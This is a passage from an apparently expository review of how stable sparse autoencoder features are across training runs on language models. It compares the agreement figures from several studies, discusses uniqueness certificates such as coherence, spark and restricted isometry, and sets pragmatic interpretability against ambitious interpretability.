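They tested seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M, with three runs of each. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients, had the highest average agreement, at 0.82. The standard design, which instead penalises the sum of the coefficients, averaged 0.47. On Gemma-2 2B, with two runs of each, TopK averaged 0.79 and the standard design 0.57. These figures are favourable, because the researchers tried several sparsity settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement.

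Individual pairs varied widely around these averages. Of the 16,383 matched pairs reported for the TopK design on Pythia, 2,743 had a similarity below 0.58, so their columns were more than 54 degrees apart. Similarity averaged 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Features that matched well also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of automatically written descriptions of the paired features from 1 to 10, and the ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar columns and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

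Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter measure. They matched columns twice, once by the dictionary and once by the encoder, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 columns each, trained on the same Pythia data in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 columns shared 30 per cent.

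| Model | Columns p | Measure | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | 16,384 | average similarity | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2 2B (Song and colleagues) | 65,536 | average similarity | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M (Nelson and colleagues) | 4096 | average similarity | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | about 32,000 | share of features in both | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | about 131,000 | share of features in both | 30% |

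Part of the difference comes from the measures. If 60 per cent of the columns matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.8, but 40 per cent would fail the 0.7 threshold. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than the standard design, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found. The two teams used different layers, dictionary sizes and ways of choosing settings, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

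Even after several training runs, another run can still find many new features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds and found that about 35 per cent of the features in an average run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had a clear meaning, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network does not use it.

Two training runs may learn similar dictionaries but produce different codes for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues compared which features were active in each run. In their standard Pythia SAEs, the dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the features active in both runs made up only 40 per cent of those active in either. With 40 active features in each code, about 23 are shared. They also prove that for some dictionaries, a different encoder can always achieve the same accuracy with different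 codes, so fixing the dictionary is not enough to determine the codes.

These disagreements come close to refuting the canonical claim. Several clearly different dictionaries of the same size and sparsity fit the same data at the level of error that researchers currently accept. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training objective, where no small change improves the fit. A single dictionary could still fit better than all of them, but finding the dictionary with the smallest error is NP-hard in general, so researchers cannot count on reaching it by training longer.

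### When agreement misleads

Experiments with a known dictionary can show whether features that agree between runs are likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random columns in 80 dimensions, using five columns at a time. Standard TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but 0.48 to the true dictionary. Some of what the runs had in common was therefore wrong. A design that forces the features into a fixed order raised the similarity to 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true dictionary.

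Song and colleagues tested SAEs with 160 columns on synthetic data whose true dictionary had only 80. The learned dictionaries matched the true columns with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because each run had room for several versions of the same true feature and learned different ones. Low agreement between runs can therefore come from having too many columns as well as from failing to find the right ones.

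Some scores also need to be compared with chance. In another of their experiments, 80 learned columns had an average similarity of about 0.74 to their matches among 800 true columns in 20 dimensions. But in 20 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.67 to the nearest of 800 random columns. Chance explains much less of the results on language models, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of only about 0.15 to the nearest of 16,384 random columns.

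Shared starting values can also make dictionaries look alike. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on two different text collections from the same starting values, and the dictionaries from their ordered design had a similarity of 0.8. They suspect many later columns had barely moved during training. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about a published comparison of SAEs that all started from one seed. A verifier should therefore compare runs with independent starting values.

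### Dictionaries built to be checked

Researchers could restrict training to dictionaries that are easier to check, instead of certifying whatever training produces. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE with 65,536 columns on mathematical text, using k = 20 and a penalty on the squared inner products between columns. Computing all the inner products at every step would take too long, so they applied the penalty to a random sample of 1024 columns at each step. They then fixed the dictionary, inserted the SAE into Gemma-2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it.

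A stronger penalty made the columns more nearly orthogonal without lowering the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. The aim was to make interventions cleaner. In one example, replacing the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua" led the model to write about Aquaman while still solving the problem correctly.

This penalty does not produce a uniqueness certificate. For k = 20, coherence would have to be below 1/39, or about 0.0256, a limit that applies to every one of the 2.1 billion pairs of columns. The Welch bound does not rule this out, since it is 0.0205 at this size. But the penalty controls only the average squared inner product. A single pair with an inner product of 0.9 would raise that average by less than one part in a million, yet it would reduce the certified sparsity to k = 1.

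High coherence between SAE features rules out a coherence certificate, but the dictionary may still be unique, as in the earlier example of six columns with neighbouring pairs, where the largest inner product was 0.58. Miller and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that high coherence makes it impossible to find a canonical dictionary. Their method also changes the language model to suit the dictionary, so even a perfect certificate would describe the modified network, which may represent concepts differently from the original.

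An exact spark certificate is easy to obtain if the dictionary has a rigid enough structure. Suppose each column lists the powers 1, t, t², … of its own number t, as in a Vandermonde matrix. Any n columns with distinct values of t are independent, so checking that all 4096 values are distinct would prove that the spark is 2305. But the dictionary would then have only 4096 adjustable numbers instead of more than nine million, so it would model the activations poorly. Columns with similar values of t would also be almost parallel, which would make the codes very sensitive to noise.

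Nelson and colleagues require restricted isometry only for the sets of columns that occur when two data vectors' codes are combined, rather than for every set of 2k columns. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this weaker condition, have small reconstruction errors and meet two conditions on the variety of their codes, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match, up to the order and signs of the features. The remaining difference tends to zero as the reconstruction error does.

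They also give a measure that is easy to compute. For each data vector, they take the 2k columns with the largest encoder values, find the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix, and average the squared differences from 1. The result was 0.183 for the standard Pythia SAE. Adding the measure to the training objective and allowing negative coefficients together reduced it to 0.114. The expected value for 80 random columns in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or about 0.103, so the new dictionary was almost as well conditioned on the column sets selected for the data as a random one.

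An average this low is still compatible with a linear dependency, because one zero eigenvalue among 80 would add only about 0.013 to the average. A stricter verifier could compute the smallest eigenvalue for each set, which takes a fraction of a second, and report the worst case in a large random sample. If one million independently drawn sets all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million fail. The theorem requires that essentially none fail and that the reconstruction error be small.

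Better conditioning also does not guarantee better agreement. On Pythia, the new training penalty lowered the average similarity between dictionaries from 0.87 to 0.86 and the overlap between the encoders' codes from 0.63 to 0.53. When a separate search algorithm computed the codes, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47. Adding the encoder with several steps gave the most accurate reconstruction but reduced the overlap between the encoders' own codes to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues suspect that separate training runs get stuck at different solutions. Another possible reason is that the Pythia data, unlike their synthetic data, are not sparse combinations of a fixed set of columns.

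### Statistical evidence for a true dictionary

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about finding features that belong to the model. They assume that its representations are sparse combinations of fixed "atomic" features, and that the dictionary of these features satisfies a lower restricted isometry bound. They prove that, under further conditions on the data, a small SAE trained at the right sparsity recovers the most common features and larger SAEs recover more. Two runs could therefore recover different rare features even when a true dictionary exists.

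Researchers can test predictions of this theory without certifying anything. Features from a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with up to 131,072 columns. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4096 columns had matches in every larger size. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no shared features and never more than 15 per cent.

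These results are hard to explain if SAE features are mostly accidents of training, and they fit the finding of Song and colleagues that frequent features are the most stable. But they support a stable core of features, which is a weaker claim than that the whole dictionary is unique. The missing 30 per cent could be rare atomic features, as the theory allows, or artifacts of the method. The tests also do not verify the restricted isometry assumption.

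Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary can be used to detect a bad one. Trained SAEs meet these conditions on their training data but fail them more often as the data become less similar to it. A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of text may therefore not be optimal for another, even for the same language model. Dorrell also shows that as an SAE grows very wide, the optimal dictionary eventually assigns a separate column to each direction in the data. The optimal features therefore depend on the width, so any claim that a dictionary is canonical has to specify it.

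### Working without a canonical dictionary

Some researchers conclude that uniqueness is the wrong goal. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, researchers can judge a dictionary by whether its features help them predict and control what the network does, and finding a second useful dictionary doesn't count against the first.

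The results of Nelson and colleagues partly support this. Across their four SAE designs on Pythia, the overlap in codes between runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. But all four designs recovered a set of known concepts with accuracy between 0.905 and 0.910, so stable codes made almost no difference on this task.

Other uses need a stronger guarantee. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and then check a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. But if training another dictionary could reveal a meaningful feature that the first one missed, not finding a feature for lying in the first would prove very little. An explanation that claims to describe the network's actual mechanism also needs a stronger guarantee, because two incompatible decompositions cannot both be the only correct one.

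The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguishes a pragmatic approach, which aims at useful safety interventions, from an ambitious one, which seeks a complete account of how a network works. Feature instability is a manageable problem for the pragmatic approach, because researchers can test each intervention directly. It is much more serious for the ambitious approach, which would need evidence that no other dictionary explains the activations equally well.
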